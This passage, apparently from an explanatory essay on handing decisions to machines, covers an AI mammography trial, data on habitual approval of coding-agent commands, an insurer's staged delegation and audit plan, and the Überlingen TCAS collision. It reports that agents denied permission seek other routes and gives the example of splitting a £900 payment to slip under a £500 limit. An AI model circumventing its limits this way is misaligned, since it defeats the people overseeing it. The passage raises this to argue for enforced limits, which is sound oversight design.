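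*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's full results for about 106,000 women. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The rest were *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. In the interim results, which cover the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group, or 44% fewer with AI.

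Those interim results also show why the division saved so much work:

| AI risk score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The trial assigned a second reader to the 7% of women with the highest scores, who had most of the cancers. It did not delegate any mammogram to the AI alone, and Gommers told ecancer, in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), that the trial does not support replacing radiologists.

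Someone will eventually ask whether women who score 1 to 7 need a reader at all. At 50 readings an hour, the rate that Lång and colleagues assume, their readings took about 610 hours of a radiologist's time, or roughly 100 hours for each cancer found. A health service can use the formula to work out the price of that time, but it has to decide for itself whether to pay it.

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI in the trial, but the difference could easily be chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. ecancer nevertheless presents it as a reduction. The trial mainly aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. Radiologists also found 76 more cancers at screening with AI, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards as interval cancers. The next screening may have found some of the extra cancers anyway, and others may never have caused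 harm. Lång and colleagues raise the second possibility because the interim results included 60 very early "in situ" cancers with AI and 38 without it.

The trial also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images. All the reading was done at one centre, mostly by experienced radiologists. Results from elsewhere are similar, though they don't come from randomised trials. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, and the readers' workload fell by a third. A German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

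An insurer can copy the design more easily than it can gather the same evidence that it works. Most missed cancers are eventually found, and a Swedish registry records them. A fraudster won't report a claim that was wrongly paid, so the insurer has to look for these mistakes itself.

### When approvals lapse without a plan

An office may drift into delegating without ever deciding to, as many users of AI coding agents have. These agents can ask for permission before running a command, which creates a record of how people's approvals change with experience.

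Experienced users of Anthropic's Claude Code let more actions through without prior approval, according to the February 2026 figures in The Greek Courier. Digital Watch reports in *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* that the agent now works for more than forty minutes without stopping in the longest sessions. Anthropic saw signs that trust had built up steadily, but noted that some people may always have wanted fewer prompts and only later changed the settings.

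By August the same company described much of the approving as a habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of habit, since most commands are safe. But when the agent asks users to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

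Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Trust in the agent is a poor reason to approve such a command, because anyone who read it could have seen the danger. If the insurer's reviewers caught errors at that rate, the insurer would gain only 8 pence from reviewing one of its least certain claims.

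Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. But independent surveys describe similar behaviour. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), participants said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. The paper warns that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

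Awareness of the risks does not seem to make people more careful either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that most were very worried about leaked secrets and unsafe commands, but those who worried more did not approve actions more carefully. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. For six of seven types of action, the 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than the others did.

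The prompts themselves are partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. Some users faced hundreds of prompts in a session.

People catch far more threats when threats are common and expected. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 40,000 plays of a browser game in which about 34% of an agent's commands were threats. The average player caught two thirds of them. Players knew they were being tested, and some did well partly by blocking everything. Only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The comparison with Anthropic's testers is loose, but it fits the older finding that people overlook rare things.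 A short queue in which 18% of the machine's proposals are wrong may therefore improve the clerks' catch rate as well as save them time.

The contrast between plans and prompts suggests asking people fewer, larger questions. In the roughly 400,000 sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made around 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A head of claims may examine a proposal to pay every storm claim under £500 much more closely than a clerk examines the three-hundredth storm claim of the week.

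### Handing over in stages

The insurer can plan its handover so that each step depends on evidence rather than on how used people have become to the machine.

| Stage | What happens to a claim | What the insurer needs to see before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Clerks decide, and the machine's answer goes only into a log | The machine does at least as well as the clerks, and its errors are mostly among its least certain answers |
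| Advice | Clerks see the machine's proposal on a random half of claims | Catch and false override rates on real work |
| Limited delegation | The machine settles small claims that staff can correct later | Six months of audits within an agreed error rate |
| Wider delegation | Clerks decide the doubtful claims and those that need a person, and the machine settles the rest | Audits continue for as long as the machine runs |

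Silent running can check things that testing on old claims can't, such as whether this winter's documents reach the machine in a form it can read. In three months it would cover about 2,500 claims. Since the machine's answers affect nobody during this stage, the insurer can also check whether the confidence scores work before relying on them. Clerks must not see the log, or their decisions will no longer be an independent comparison.

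The advice stage mainly provides evidence about the clerks. An insurer that intends to delegate small claims outright can keep this stage short for them, because clerks who approve good proposals for months will stop reading them. The stage should last longer for doubtful claims, since clerks will continue to handle those.

The first claims to delegate should be those where a mistake does little harm and someone can correct it. For the insurer, these are mostly small payments. Wrongly paying £200 costs the insurer only that amount, whereas wrongly refusing a claim can leave a family without heating. But people who are paid too much usually have no reason to complain, unlike those who are refused, so the insurer has to search for its payment errors.

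Limits on delegation should be built into the payment system, not just given to the machine as instructions. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that when a user denies agents permission, they look for another route because their developers designed them to. An agent with permission to pay up to £500 might settle a £900 claim in two instalments. The payment system should therefore add up everything paid on a claim and block any payment that would take the total over the limit.

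Once nobody checks the delegated claims, the insurer needs to audit a random sample. If a fault affects 1% of them, the chance that 300 audited claims include at least one affected claim is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

For a fault that affects one claim in a thousand, the chance is only 26%. If the auditors recognise a fault only half the time they see it, the 95% falls to 78%, and they would need to review about 600 claims to restore it.

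If the insurer audits 25 claims a month, it will take four months on average to reach the first claim with a fault that affects 1% of claims. At 8,000 delegated claims a year, about 27 claimants would have had a wrong decision by then. The insurer can shorten the delay by auditing more claims in the months after a change to the machine. It should also pick some of the sample at random, because auditors who choose only suspicious-looking claims will miss faults in claims that look normal.

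Before delegating, the insurer should write down what would make it return decisions to people. Otherwise, if results worsen, a manager who has promised savings will find reasons to wait for another month's figures. The Swedish researchers had to decide this before their trial began. They feared that single reading would miss cancers, so they set a rule that they could stop the trial if detection fell to three cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual five. They also tracked the share of women whom radiologists called back, because a fall could have been an early sign of missed cancers.

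The trigger for taking decisions back from the machine should be high enough that chance alone rarely sets it off. The machine is wrong on 1.75% of the claims outside the least certain fifth, so 300 audits should find about five errors. If the insurer set the trigger at 11 errors, an unchanged machine would reach it by chance about one year in fifty. If the error rate doubled, the audits would find 11 or more errors only about half the time, and if it tripled, about nine times in ten. A lower threshold would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms. The insurer could double the audit at eight errors and take decisions back at 11.

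If Claude Code's automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, within a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The insurer could likewise return a whole type of claim to clerks when the machine's confidence in those claims suddenly drops, without waiting for an audit.

People also have to be available to take the decisions back. If a clerk needs 20 minutes to decide a claim from scratch, 8,000 claims a year take about 50 hours a week. An insurer that has let those clerks go will be tempted to ignore its own trigger. It could plan a cheaper fallback, such as paying all small claims while it repairs the system, but it needs to agree on that beforehand too.

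### When the person should give way

Sometimes the safest rule is for people to follow the machine. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying towards each other near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The two systems coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

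In 2002, a Tupolev and a Boeing collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on the two planes, according to the official German report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). TCAS, the automated collision-avoidance system, had instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb, but the air traffic controller told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The Boeing's crew were following their own TCAS instruction to descend, according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* reports that the Tupolev received a stronger instruction to climb eight seconds before the collision.

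The controller had less information than the machines. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, by a pilot, says that the controller was working at two screens, that his telephones were out of action, and that he did not know his warning system was out of action too. He also did not know what instructions TCAS had given either crew. A pilot in such a disagreement has no time to work out who is right, and the safe choice depends on what the other pilot is doing, because both aircraft may descend if one crew follows TCAS and the other follows the controller.

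EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, already knew of the danger. Its *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) describes earlier incidents in which crews responded badly to TCAS instructions, including one in which a controller gave a contrary instruction. EUROCONTROL was preparing the bulletin when the planes collided, and published it that month with the advice that all crews should follow TCAS. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the German investigators found the international rules at the time ambiguous, and that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. According to Code7700, the international aviation authority now agrees that a TCAS instruction takes priority over the controller's.

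In the formula, the harm from a wrong override here is loss of life, and even a few seconds of review may be too long. Pilots still fly the aircraft, but they no longer have to choose between conflicting instructions in an emergency.

Claims offices have a few decisions like this. Suppose the insurer's software freezes any large payment if the claimant's bank details changed in the past day. A fraudster who has taken over a claimant's account will phone and beg a clerk to release the money, with a story about a child in an unheated house. The clerk hears only the caller, and the more convincing he sounds, the more likely she is to override a correct warning. The insurer should let her speed up the identity check but not let her release the payment until the check is complete.
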